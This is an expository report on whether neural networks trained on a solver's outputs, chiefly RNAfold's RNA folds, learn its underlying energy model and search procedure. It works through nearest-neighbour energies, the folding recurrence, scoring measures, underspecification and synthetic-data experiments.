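# Whether neural networks trained on a solver's outputs learn its underlying model, and what accuracy can show

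## Folding programs, the networks that imitate them, and what "learning the model" can mean

RNAfold is a program that predicts how a strand of RNA folds back on itself. It uses a table of energies, most of which trace back to laboratory measurements, and searches for the fold with the lowest total energy. In *RNAformer*, Franke, Runge and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict folds without the table or the search, using only RNA sequences and the folds that RNAfold had returned for them. On sequences from groups of related RNAs that were absent from its training, the largest version reproduced RNAfold's fold exactly in 83.5% of cases. Franke and colleagues read this as a sign that the network can learn "the underlying biophysical model".

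The network may have learned the model. But a network can also score highly by fitting the pattern of inputs and outputs while computing something quite different inside, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. In this report, a *solver* is a program like RNAfold that computes its answer from an explicit model by a known procedure, and a *student network* is a network trained on a solver's outputs. The same doubt arises for student networks trained on chess engines, grammar parsers and programs that compute planetary orbits. We start with RNA folding because its solver's model is written down in full and small cases fit on a page.

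### Pairs, loops and nesting

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, called bases, written A, C, G and U. The chain is flexible, and bases far apart on it can bind: G with C, A with U, and G with U. The *secondary structure* of an RNA is the list of which positions pair with which. It leaves out the three-dimensional shape. Sacco, Bussi and Sanguinetti (2026) explain in their review, *Machine Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction*, that the secondary structure forms quickly and acts as the scaffold for that shape.

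If position i pairs with j, then i+1 often pairs with j−1, and a run of such pairs forms a short double helix. *Free Energy Evaluation*, part of the documentation for ViennaRNA (the package that contains RNAfold), describes a structure as a collection of loops, where each base pair closes one loop. A hairpin loop has one closing pair and otherwise only unpaired bases. An internal loop lies between two pairs. It is called a *stack* if no unpaired bases separate the pairs, and a bulge if there are unpaired bases on only one side. A multibranch loop joins three or more helices. The exterior loop is everything outside all the pairs, including the two ends of the strand.

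Dot-bracket notation writes a structure on one line, with a dot for each unpaired base and matching brackets for each pair. For the 23-base sequence CUACGGCGCGGCGCCCUUGGCGA, ViennaRNA's *The Program RNAfold* shows the output `...........((((...)))).` with an energy of −5.00 kcal/mol. This structure has four pairs, a hairpin loop of three bases, and twelve unpaired bases outside the hairpin. Networks usually work with a square matrix instead, with a row and a column for every base and a 1 wherever the row's base pairs with the column's.

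Brackets of one type can only describe nested pairs, where any two pairs either sit side by side or one encloses the other. The Nearest Neighbor Database, a catalogue of folding energies from a University of Rochester laboratory, defines a *pseudoknot* as two pairs i–j and i′–j′ that cross, meaning i < i′ < j < j′. Roughly 40% of RNAs contain pseudoknots, according to Sacco and colleagues, but RNAfold never returns one. Excluding them makes the search faster. An algorithm can find the lowest-energy nested structure in time that grows only as a power of the RNA's length, but no such algorithm is known when arbitrary pseudoknots are allowed, because that problem is NP-hard.

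### An energy for every structure

The *nearest-neighbour model* assigns an energy to each nested structure. It assumes that the energy of a pair or loop depends only on its own bases and the pairs directly next to it, and that the energy of the whole structure is the sum over its parts (Yang, Pham and colleagues, 2025, *Advances in RNA secondary structure prediction and RNA modifications*). The completely unpaired strand counts as zero, so a fold with a negative total is more stable than the unpaired strand.

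Take the ten-base strand GGGAAAACCC. It can fold into a hairpin, `(((....)))`, with three G–C pairs and a loop of four As. A helix of P pairs has P−1 stacks, so this one has two. Each of them contributes −3.26 kcal/mol in the worked sums of the Nearest Neighbor Database's *Hairpin Loops* page (−3.3 will do). Starting a hairpin loop of four bases costs 5.6 kcal/mol in an example that Yang and colleagues give. One more term covers the first and last A of the loop, which lie against the closing pair and stabilise it slightly. Its size depends on the closing pair, and −1 is a fair round value here, given that the database uses −0.8 for the same two bases against an A–U pair. The total is

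$$-3.3 - 3.3 + 5.6 - 1.0 = -2.0 \text{ kcal/mol.}$$

At body temperature that corresponds to about 26 folded strands for every unfolded one.

If the middle G is replaced with an A, no G–C pair can stack directly on another. Both −3.3 terms disappear, and every fold the strand can still form has an energy above zero. The *minimum free energy structure*, which has the lowest energy under the model and is the one RNAfold returns, is therefore the unpaired strand. Changing one base has removed all three pairs, including the two whose own bases stayed the same, and a student has to predict effects like this correctly.

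The full model has about 13,000 parameters, which the standard method extrapolates from about 300 that chemists fitted to experiments (Krueger, Aviran and colleagues, 2025, *Differentiable Folding for Nearest Neighbor Model Optimization*). The Nearest Neighbor Database's *Help* page lists the error in each term as under 0.1 kcal/mol for ordinary helices and roughly 0.5 kcal/mol for the other terms.

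RNAfold's model also simplifies how real RNA folds. *Caveats to Deep Learning Approaches to RNA Secondary Structure Prediction* (Flamm, Wielach and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's predictions average about 67% accuracy on RNAs with known structures, with wide variation. A network that copied RNAfold perfectly would therefore copy its mistakes too. Whether a network has learned RNAfold's model and whether it has learned how RNA folds are separate questions, and evidence on one can mislead about the other.

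### The folding recurrence

The number of possible structures grows exponentially with the length of the strand, so RNAfold cannot list them all. Instead, it uses *dynamic programming*, which solves the problem for short stretches of the strand, stores the best answers, and builds the answers for longer stretches from them. This works because the energy is a sum. If the best structure for the whole strand contains a pair p–q, the structure inside p–q must be the best option for that interval, since otherwise replacing it with a better one would lower the total.

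In slightly simplified form, the program stores two numbers for each interval from i to j. V(i, j) is the lowest energy of the interval if i and j pair with each other. W(i, j) is the lowest energy of the interval with no such condition. For W there are two possibilities. Either i pairs with j, or the interval splits at some position k into two parts that do not interact:

$$W(i,j) = \min\Big\{\, V(i,j),\ \min_{i \le k < j}\big[\,W(i,k) + W(k+1,j)\,\big] \Big\}, \qquad W(i,i) = 0.$$

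(Leaving base i unpaired is the split at k = i.) For V, the pair i–j closes a loop, and the program takes the cheapest of the kinds of loop it could be:

$$V(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} \text{hairpin}(i,j) \\ \text{internal}(i,j,p,q) + V(p,q) & \text{for some } i<p<q<j \\ a + M(i+1,k) + M(k+1,j-1) & \text{for some } k \end{cases}$$

The middle line includes the simple stack, where p = i+1 and q = j−1. The last line covers the multibranch loop, with a fixed penalty a for opening it. M is a third table, much like W, except that its intervals must contain at least one helix and each helix adds a small penalty. If the bases at i and j cannot pair, or fewer than three bases lie between them, V(i, j) is infinite.

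The program fills the tables from short intervals to long ones. For GGGAAAACCC it starts with the innermost pair, where V(3, 8) is the energy of the hairpin loop alone, 5.6 − 1.0 = +4.6. Adding one stack gives V(2, 9) = −3.3 + 4.6 = +1.3, and adding the second gives V(1, 10) = −3.3 + 1.3 = −2.0. No split of the strand does better, so W(1, 10) is also −2.0, and the program recovers the structure by tracing back through the choices that produced this number. Both partial results, +4.6 and +1.3, are worse than no fold, so a procedure that discarded such fragments along the way would never reach the hairpin.

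The running time is cubic because a strand of n bases has about n²/2 intervals, and each one has up to n places to split. For 200 bases that makes 19,900 intervals and 1,333,300 splits, and doubling the length multiplies the number of splits by roughly eight. Programs cap the size of internal loops, which would otherwise add another factor of n. The tables take memory proportional to n².

Computational linguists know this algorithm as CKY (for Cocke, Kasami and Younger). It takes a weighted grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules with a weight on each, and finds the derivation of a sentence with the lowest total weight. For each stretch from word i to word j and each grammatical category, it tries every split point k and stores the lowest weight of deriving that stretch. Replacing words with bases and categories with the tables V, W and M gives the folding recurrence, with rules such as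 "an interval is two intervals side by side" or "an interval is a pair around a smaller interval". RNA researchers have long known about the resemblance. Krueger and colleagues refer to the recursions as a folding grammar, and a family of older methods uses stochastic context-free grammars, whose weights are negative logarithms of probabilities rather than energies. Experiments on networks that parse sentences therefore examine the same kind of computation that a network trained to imitate RNAfold would need.

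### Reasons to imitate a solver

The usual argument for replacing a solver with a network is speed. I think this argument is unpersuasive for short RNAs, and the numbers support this.

An ordinary processor can evaluate a million or so splits in a fraction of a second. Franke and colleagues report a similar time for their network, under a second per sequence on a modern GPU. Their network also needs so much memory that, at a maximum length of 500 bases, only one training example fitted on a 40-gigabyte GPU. Speed matters more in fields where one run of the solver takes hours.

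The better reason to train on a solver's output is the shortage of experimental data. Sacco and colleagues note that fewer than 0.01% of the non-coding RNAs in RNAcentral, a large public database, have experimentally validated structures. Existing collections are also unbalanced. Flamm and colleagues found that four RNA families dominate the more than 100,000 sequences in bpRNA, the set that most groups train on. A solver removes the shortage because anyone can generate random sequences and fold them with RNAfold, producing as many examples as computing time allows. This also gives full control over sequence length and avoids hidden relationships between training and test sequences.

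Flamm and colleagues proposed using such data as a controlled test of network designs. If a design cannot learn RNAfold's rules, which are simpler than nature's, researchers can discard it before using scarce natural data on it. If it can learn them, researchers can train it on synthetic folds first and use natural data only for finer corrections. Flamm and colleagues state openly that they are assuming success on synthetic data carries over to real data and vice versa.

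### How the training works

RNAformer, the network of Franke and colleagues, takes in a sequence and outputs a matrix of pair probabilities. It starts by building a grid with one cell for every two positions i and j, and fills each cell with a list of numbers that depends on the bases at those positions. Six processing blocks then update the grid. Each block updates every cell using first the other cells along one axis of the grid, then those along the other axis (*axial attention*), and then the cell's immediate neighbours. The largest version runs the grid through the blocks several times. A last step turns each cell into the network's probability that i pairs with j.

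Training compares this matrix with the one for RNAfold's structure, cell by cell, using the cross-entropy loss

$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big],$$

where y is 1 for a pair and 0 otherwise, and p is the network's probability. A true pair to which the network gives 0.9 costs 0.11, and one to which it gives 0.1 costs 2.30. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters step by step to bring the average down. Nearly all cells are zeros (a 200-base strand has 40,000 cells and at most 200 ones), so Franke and colleagues hid 60% of the unpaired cells from the loss to steady the training.

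The training targets contain no energies. For GGGAAAACCC, the target lists only the pairs 1 with 10, 2 with 9 and 3 with 8. It leaves out the final energy of −2.0, the intermediate value of +1.3 and the energy of the next-best structure. Any student that learns something like the nearest-neighbour model has therefore inferred it from the lowest-energy structures alone.

The output format also allows matrices that aren't legal structures, because one base may get two partners and pairs may cross. Flamm and colleagues therefore scored some of their networks' matrices directly and turned others into structures by keeping the highest entry in each row, rounding to 0 or 1 and removing pseudoknots.

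### Scoring the copy

Plain accuracy is uninformative on such matrices because nearly all the cells are zero. A 40-base strand has 780 possible pairs. If RNAfold predicts ten of them, a network that predicts none still gets 770 cells right, an accuracy of 98.7%. Researchers therefore use measures that ignore or discount correctly predicted zeros.

Suppose the student predicts nine pairs on that strand and eight of them are among RNAfold's ten. The share of predicted pairs that are right is 8/9, and the share of true pairs that the student found is 8/10. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of these two shares, here 0.84. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) also counts the cells that both leave empty:

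$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no better than chance. With 8 true positives, 1 false positive, 2 false negatives and 769 true negatives, it is 0.84, the same as F1. The two measures are usually close on large, mostly empty matrices, so the F1 scores that Franke and colleagues report can be roughly compared with the MCC values that Flamm and colleagues mostly report.

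The *solved fraction* is a stricter measure, the share of test sequences whose whole structure the student gets exactly right, so the strand above counts as a failure. The two kinds of measure can differ widely. A student that misses one pair out of twenty on every sequence and adds no false pairs has an F1 of 0.974 and a solved fraction of zero.

None of these measures accounts for how close the competing structures are in energy. If two structures differ by 0.1 kcal/mol, RNAfold still returns only the lower-energy one, and a student that predicts the other may lose most of its score on that sequence even though its implicit energies are nearly right. A student with poor energies can still score perfectly on a sequence with one overwhelmingly stable helix.

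### Three claims under one phrase

"The network learned the model" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest sense is *output agreement*, in which the student matches the solver on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. F1, MCC and the solved fraction measure this agreement, but only for the distribution tested. A network that agrees with the solver on random 70-base strands may not agree with it on sequences that resemble natural RNAs.

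A stronger claim is that the student computes the *same function* as the solver, matching it on every input the solver accepts. No test set can establish this by enumeration, since there are more than 10¹²⁰ sequences of 200 bases. A single disagreement refutes it, so a student with a solved fraction of 83.5% does not compute the same function. People who say such a network learned the model presumably mean something looser, for instance that its errors are small slips in an otherwise correct computation, which is a claim about what happens inside the network.

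The third claim, *same mechanism*, is that the student computes quantities that play the roles of the solver's energies and partial solutions, and uses them to produce its answer. For GGGAAAACCC, something in the network would have to vary as V(2, 9) does, and changing it would have to change the predicted pairs as the recurrence implies. The network need not copy the solver line by line. A network with six blocks, even one that reuses them a few times, can hardly fill the table one interval length at a time for a 200-base strand. It would have to combine intervals in some more parallel order, and that would still count as the same mechanism. The same mechanism also doesn't guarantee the same function, because a network could run the right computation with small numerical errors and choose wrongly between structures with nearly equal energies.

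The solver's own model consists of the energies and the procedure that minimises them, and RNA researchers have long varied one while keeping the other. CONTRAfold, an early machine-learning method, kept the dynamic programming but replaced the measured energies with scores learned from known structures. Krueger and colleagues also keep the recursions fixed, and refit the nearest-neighbour energies by gradient descent. LinearFold-V instead keeps RNAfold's energies and changes the procedure. It scans the strand from end to end, keeping only the most promising partial structures, and runs in time proportional to the strand's length. On two benchmarks of experimentally determined structures, Franke and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.592 and 0.771 for LinearFold-V, against 0.593 and 0.775 for RNAfold. The two programs may still disagree on individual sequences, but their similar averages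 show how little an accuracy score may reveal about the procedure behind it.

A student network could likewise learn only one of the two parts, the energies or the search. With good energies and a poor search, it might always commit to the most stable helix first. On a strand where one helix of −8 kcal/mol blocks two others of −5 each, it would then predict the single helix and miss the pair, which totals −10. A student with a sound search and poor energies would predict properly nested, complete structures, but it would choose wrongly between rivals whose ranking depends on details such as the exact energy penalty of a bulge. An F1 score does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

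## Why matching outputs does not settle the mechanism

Suppose a student network made neither kind of error. It matched RNAfold on every strand in a test of n random strands, each 70 bases long. No test can cover a noticeable share of the 4⁷⁰ such strands (about 1.4 × 10⁴²), but a statistical guarantee is still possible. Let ε be the probability that the student disagrees with RNAfold on a newly drawn strand. If the test strands are independent draws, the student passes all n of them with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Any ε that puts this probability below 5% is hard to square with a perfect score, which leaves, with 95% confidence,

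$$\varepsilon \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 strands, that means the network disagrees with the solver on at most 0.03% of strands of this length, which could still be about 4 × 10³⁸ strands. This limit doesn't hold if the developers used the same test strands to choose among several versions of the network.

It also applies only to strands drawn in the same way as the test strands. For example, random strands can rarely form an unbroken helix of twenty pairs. Two random bases can pair with probability 6/16, so twenty given pairs of positions all match with probability 3 × 10⁻⁹. A 70-base strand has 406 places for such a helix, so fewer than one random strand in 800,000 can form one. A student that got only these strands wrong would have a 99% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random strands. Yet long hairpins of roughly this kind, usually with a few mismatches, are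 common in natural RNA. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

### Structures do not fix the energies

Even unlimited testing could not fully determine the energies, because RNAfold returns only the most stable structure. Suppose a strand's two most stable candidates are A, at −5.0 kcal/mol, and B, at −4.2. RNAfold returns A, and it would still return A if both energies were doubled or if B were much less stable.

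| | Energy of A | Energy of B | RNAfold's answer | Odds of A to B at 37 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original energies | −5.0 | −4.2 | A | 3.7 |
| Both doubled | −10.0 | −8.4 | A | 13 |
| B raised | −5.0 | −1.0 | A | 660 |

A student trained on the answers alone sees the same target in all three rows.

A structure's energy is a sum of parameters, each multiplied by the number of times its loop or stack occurs, so "A has lower energy than B" is a linear inequality in the parameters. Together, the inequalities for one strand define a cone in the space of parameter values, and every set of parameters inside that cone gives the same lowest-energy structures. *Parametric analysis of RNA folding* (Hower and Heitsch, 2009) worked this out for a simplified model that treats structures as trees. *Geometric combinatorics and computational molecular biology* (Drellich, Gainer-Dewar and colleagues, 2015)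 extended the analysis to real sequences by varying the three penalties for multibranch loops. A small change to the parameters alters the lowest-energy structures only if the parameters lie near the edge of a cone, and multiplying all of them by the same positive number never does.

More strands help narrow down the parameters, because each adds its own cone and the true parameters must lie where all the cones overlap. For example, B's loops also occur in other strands, and making them as unstable as the third row requires might produce the wrong winner there. Training on millions of folds could therefore narrow the ratios between energies considerably. But no number of strands can determine the overall scale, because doubling every energy preserves every winner. Quantities inside a student that are only proportional to the energies in kcal/mol should therefore count as energies.

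Probabilities carry more information. A real strand moves between structures, and in equilibrium it spends a share of its time in structure S equal to

$$P(S) = \frac{e^{-E(S)/RT}}{Z},$$

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all structures. At 37 °C the constant RT is 0.616 kcal/mol (*Describing the structural robustness landscape of bacterial small RNAs* uses this value). The odds of A to B are then e^(0.8/0.616), or about 3.7, and doubling the energies raises them to about 13. If A contains a base pair that B lacks, and no other structure matters much, that pair has a probability of 79% with the original energies and 93% with the doubled ones. A student trained on pair probabilities would have to get this difference right.

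*Fast and accurate structure probability estimation for simultaneous alignment and folding* points out that the formula can be run backwards if the probability of every structure is known. This gives each structure's energy up to a shared constant, which is fixed by the unpaired strand because its energy is zero by definition. Pair probabilities give less information because each is a sum over many structures, but they can still be enough. In *A method for estimating energy parameters of RNAs by differentiating base-pairing probabilities*, Yamamura, Terai and Asai (2025) hid 15 known stacking energies for a chemically modified form of A and tried to recover them. They set each to −1.00 kcal/mol, computed how likely each base was to be paired in 135 designed sequences, and adjusted the energies to reduce the mismatch with the true probabilities. After 300 passes through the sequences, the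 estimates had converged on the known values. This was a favourable case because the method already contained the folding recursions and all the other energies, while a student network starts with neither.

Researchers who want physically meaningful energies also use direct measurements. Krueger and colleagues fitted their parameters to known structures and to 1,817 melting experiments, each of which gives the energy of a particular fold. When they gave more weight to one kind of data, the parameters fitted the other kind less well.

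### One function, many procedures

A program could fold GGGAAAACCC by listing every possible structure, adding up each one's energy and keeping the lowest. RNAfold fills tables instead. Apart from ties, the two programs give the same answer on every strand short enough for the listing to finish, so no comparison of their answers could tell them apart. (Their running times could, but a student network takes about the same time for any strand of a given length.)

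*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain. In both, each unit computes, with some noise, whether an odd number of its inputs is active. For every input, the two networks give the same output probabilities at a fixed delay. So no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

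Ordinary training also produces such differences, so they aren't limited to constructed pairs. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of some hidden units with those from a different input, and checked whether the output switched to the answer for that input. The smallest set that switched it more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of this variation may come from the cut-off, which excludes a set that succeeds 89% of the time but includes one that succeeds 91% of the time. Their results for a small language model, Pythia-160m, are harder to explain that way. In ten training runs that differed only in the random seed, the model reached 91 to 99% accuracy at picking the right name to complete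 a sentence. In one run, a single attention head, one of the model's 144 units for moving information between words, carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts. In another run, the best single head did so on 23.6%.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give the algebra for a very simple case, a network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another:

$$\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,x.$$

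Any invertible matrix Q changes the hidden activity but leaves the output the same. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to choose weights that kept the outputs correct while the hidden activity, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. Not every such change alters the mechanism in the sense that matters here. If Q only rotates or rescales the hidden activity, someone who could read an energy from it before still can. But the algebra means that we cannot infer any particular internal picture from correct outputs alone.

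### Equal scores, different models

Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Leo Breiman described it in 2001. The random seed alone can cause it. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) recounts that Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Later work uses the term *model multiplicity*, which *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) defines as the existence of many equally good models that differ in their individual predictions or in other properties.

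*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) distinguishes two cases that also apply to student networks. Two models may agree on all the data but weight the inputs differently, or they may contradict each other on particular examples. When a solver supplies the correct answers, a contradiction means that at least one student is wrong. Average accuracy does not show how often students contradict each other. Two students that each solve 83.5% of test strands might fail on the same strands, or they might fail on entirely different ones and so disagree on 33% of the test.

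D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model, with no neural network, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this rate from early case counts. If D is ten days and β is 0.2, the growth rate is 0.1 per day, the same as if D is two days and β is 0.6. But the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5%. D'Amour and colleagues generated data from these equations, fitted the same equations to the early part, and got forecasts whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart, depending on the starting value for D. So a student could have the right form of model built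 in and still learn the wrong parameter values.

They found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from one British dataset. Each predictor used a different selection from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out British data. On people from other backgrounds, their performance varied far more, and a predictor's rank on the British data hardly predicted its rank on these people (rank correlation 0.135).

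### Errors refute more than successes confirm

A single disagreement between the network and the solver refutes the claim that they compute the same function only if the network's answer is wrong, and the two answers may instead be tied. *Sampling-based Continuous Optimization with Coupled Variables for RNA Design* notes that most folding methods choose arbitrarily between structures tied for the lowest energy, so a network that picks a different one from the solver has not made an error.

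One check is to compute the energy of the student's structure with RNAfold's own table. If the energy equals the minimum, the student's structure ties with RNAfold's. If it is 0.05 kcal/mol higher, a network running the right recurrence with slightly imprecise numbers could have produced the structure. If it is 4 kcal/mol higher, slight imprecision is no longer a plausible explanation. A matrix that gives one base two partners has no energy under the model. Sorting a student's failures this way would be more informative than the solved fraction alone. Still, a few large errors wouldn't prove that the student never uses the mechanism, since it might run something like the recurrence on most strands and fail to do so on others.

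Ties cause more trouble in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the winning chances that the engine Stockfish assigns to each move. They recorded every forced checkmate as 100%, so a mate in three moves tied with a mate in five. Their network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game.

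A success is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a student either runs something like the folding recurrence or looks for complementary stretches and settles conflicts with rules of thumb. If both hypotheses predict 95% agreement on random strands, observing 95% leaves the odds between them unchanged. He and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a rival mechanism predicts the same results for every experiment the tester can run. Then a procedure that endorses the favoured mechanism at most 5% of the time when it is false will also endorse it at most 5% of the time when it is true, no matter how much data the tester collects.

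High accuracy does rule out mechanisms that would produce low accuracy. Ruoss and colleagues show this with 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the starting positions appeared in the training data, but their largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, so it cannot have been looking up memorised positions. But a lookup table is the weakest alternative to Stockfish's search. Many other methods can evaluate a new position, and the score rules out only those too inaccurate to achieve it.

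### Assumptions that would make accuracy count for more

Accuracy would be stronger evidence that a network has learned the solver's procedure if something else, such as limited capacity, had already ruled out many of the alternatives. If a network were so small that only the solver's procedure could fit inside it, a high score would imply that procedure. Nobody has shown this for folding. It would take a proof that every shortcut needing less capacity scores worse, and the networks in use have far more parameters than the roughly 13,000 in the energy model. A network's limits can also make a high score evidence of a different procedure, as when it has too few successive steps to run any version of the recurrence on long strands but still scores well on them.

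A preference for simple functions is more promising, because training does seem to have one. If strong enough, it could determine some of what happens inside the network. Braun and colleagues show that if their two-layer network has the smallest weights that solve the task, the task's data completely determine which inputs produce similar hidden activity. They also find that robustness to noise in the weights forces such a solution, but good generalisation and robustness to noisy inputs do not. This suggests testing a student by making small random changes to its weights and checking whether it stays accurate, though the proofs cover only linear networks and the evidence for others comes from simulations.

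Relying on simplicity here has two problems. The Pythia runs used one training recipe and still ended up with different internal arrangements, so any preference that recipe has did not single out one arrangement. The nearest-neighbour model is also not obviously the simplest function that scores well, since the rule "pair up the longest complementary stretches" is much shorter to state. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem that no learning method extrapolates better than another when averaged over all possible functions. A method does well on new inputs only if the functions it tends to learn resemble the true one, and an appeal to simplicity assumes that resemblance.

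Better test coverage helps most with the claim that the student and the solver compute the same function. A computer can check all 1,048,576 strands of ten bases, but strands this short leave out much of the model. A multibranch loop needs at least twelve bases, and many more before its helices can offset its energy penalty, so a student could pass the complete ten-base test with absurd multibranch energies. On longer strands, a tester has to choose which cases to include, ideally those on which plausible rival models would give different answers. Even complete coverage would show only that the student and the solver compute the same function, not that they use the same mechanism, as the listing program and RNAfold illustrate.

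### Whether an approximation is enough

Some researchers would say that this standard is too strict, because a network that gives nearly the same answers as an algorithm on new inputs has learned it in the only sense worth having. Teachers likewise judge whether a pupil has learned long division by marking the answers. Ruoss and colleagues describe large networks as a technique for "general algorithm approximation" and contrast this with the view that they are "mere" pattern recognisers. Their chess network has no explicit search, yet its rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans is at grandmaster level. They acknowledge that it falls short of Stockfish, which solved 99.8% of the puzzles used to test the network.

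Right answers are better evidence of a pupil's method than of a student network's. Teachers know the usual wrong methods and the mistakes each one produces, so a page of right answers rules out most of them. Researchers are still identifying the wrong methods that student networks use. The rest of the dispute is partly about what "learn" means, and it is more useful to ask what someone wants to do with the network.

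Output agreement is enough for many purposes. Someone who wants to screen a million designed RNAs, similar to those in the test set, can use the student network to pick the best thousand and then run RNAfold on those. A chess player who wants a strong opponent has no reason to care how a program selects its moves. In both cases the user can measure the error rate on the relevant inputs, and knowing the mechanism adds little.

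The measured error rate no longer applies when the student extrapolates to a new kind of input. If the solver is fast, a user can test the student against it on those inputs. The mechanism becomes important when the solver is too slow for that, which is also when a student is most useful. Knowing the mechanism would give some idea of where to expect failure, though it would not guarantee success. For example, a network with a fixed number of steps may have too few for longer strands.

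Changed parameters are a harder case. In the epidemic example, suppose doctors start isolating patients after two days. If people had been infectious for ten days, each case now infects 0.4 others and the outbreak dies out, but if they had been infectious for only two, isolation has no effect and each case still infects 1.2 others. The two fitted models agreed on all the early data but lead to opposite conclusions about whether isolation works. RNAfold can handle a modified base once someone supplies its stacking energies. A student network that has only matched RNAfold's folds has no obvious place to put those numbers and would probably need retraining.

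Scientific explanation depends most directly on the mechanism. In the nearest-neighbour model, changing the middle G of GGGAAAACCC destroys the hairpin because the strand loses both stacks. A student network may correctly predict the structures before and after the change without containing anything that corresponds to a stack, just as a network can predict orbits without using Newton's law. The missing explanation matters little with RNAfold, because its energy table is public. It would matter more with a network trained on experimental structures, because no existing table is fully right and researchers might hope to learn a better one from the network.

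## Training on random sequences: what networks copied from RNAfold and what they missed

Flamm and colleagues raised the problem for RNA in 2022. Other groups had reported large gains in accuracy on natural RNAs, but those data are so unbalanced that either the data or the network could explain a failure on an unfamiliar RNA. Flamm and colleagues instead generated random strands, mostly 70 bases long, with equal proportions of the four bases, and folded them with RNAfold.

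RNAfold's mistakes do not undermine such an experiment. Hofacker (2022), in *Experiments in Deep Learning for RNA Secondary Structure Prediction*, a talk on the same work, argues that synthetic data only have to be as complex as the real problem. He adds that a network that cannot learn to emulate RNAfold will not solve real folding either. The second claim is less certain, because evolution tends to favour RNAs that fold reliably, whereas a random strand may have several structures of nearly equal energy. Natural RNAs could therefore be easier to predict.

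### Paired or unpaired

Flamm and colleagues began with a simplified task in which networks predicted only whether each base was paired, not with which partner. They trained nine networks on 80,000 strands of 70 bases and checked them on 20,000 more. Six used a window of 15, 35 or 71 bases centred on the base being predicted. The other three were recurrent networks that processed the whole strand in both directions.

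All nine networks did badly. The best, a recurrent network with three layers, had a Matthews correlation of 0.207 and classified 67.6% of bases correctly, compared with about half for guessing. Flamm and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned little more than that A is unpaired more often than G. A wider window did not help. The simplest networks had a correlation of 0.120 with a 15-base window and 0.118 with a 71-base window, although the wider window contains far more of a base's possible partners.

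Flamm and colleagues conclude from this that nobody can predict whether a base is paired without predicting the full structure. That is plausible, because in a hairpin like GGGAAAACCC, changing the middle G also unpairs the first G, and a network would have to do something close to folding the strand to predict that.

A list of pairs also identifies which bases are paired, so any network that predicts pairs well can do the simplified task too. The low scores may therefore be partly due to how these networks were designed and trained. They had no grid of possible pairs to work on, and their training targets didn't specify which base paired with which.

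### Predicting the pairs

For the full task, Flamm and colleagues rebuilt SPOT-RNA, a well-known 2019 network. Like RNAformer, it works on a grid of possible pairs, but it mainly uses convolutional layers, which update each cell from the cells around it. On 70-base strands, three variants reached Matthews correlations of 0.554, 0.580 and 0.640. Only the best variant had a recurrent block, which can carry information across the whole grid. RNAfold predicts about 18 pairs on a typical strand of this length, so a score of 0.640 corresponds roughly to finding 11 or 12 of them.

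Flamm and colleagues did not sort the errors by energy, so the scores leave open how many were near-ties.

Flamm and colleagues made four training sets of 30,000 strands each, all between 25 and 100 bases but with different length distributions, and tested every network on new strands from all four. The network trained on mostly very short strands scored 0.75 on new strands of the same kind, where the other networks scored 0.68 to 0.71. On the sets with longer strands, it scored 0.57 to 0.63. That is only 0.01 to 0.03 below the best network on each set, although they describe it as poor.

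The same network scored 0.87 on its training strands and 0.75 on new ones. It had evidently memorised part of its training set, and would probably have done better with more data.

### Checking the structures statistically

Because a score also doesn't show whether the predicted structures look like RNAfold's, Flamm and colleagues counted the parts of the structures predicted by their best variant, which was trained on 70-base strands. The proportions of pair types almost exactly matched RNAfold's. At 70 bases, G–C pairs made up 51.9% of RNAfold's pairs and 51.8% of the network's, and only about 1 in 10,000 predicted pairs joined bases that cannot pair under RNAfold's rules. The loops matched less evenly, as the averages for 2,000 strands of 100 bases show.

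| Average per 100-base strand | RNAfold | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Paired bases | 54.1 | 43.3 |
| Hairpin loops | 2.31 | 2.14 |
| Internal loops | 2.89 | 2.63 |
| Bulges | 1.59 | 1.08 |
| Multibranch loops | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Unpaired bases in multibranch loops | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Flamm and colleagues single out multibranch loops, which the network predicted less often than RNAfold and made too large, with a median of 16 unpaired bases against RNAfold's 9. They note that these loops are rare in the training data and depend on bases far apart in the strand, while the two sides of a hairpin or internal loop are close together in the grid. The network also predicted about a third too few bulges, its largest shortfall for any kind of loop, but their text doesn't discuss them.

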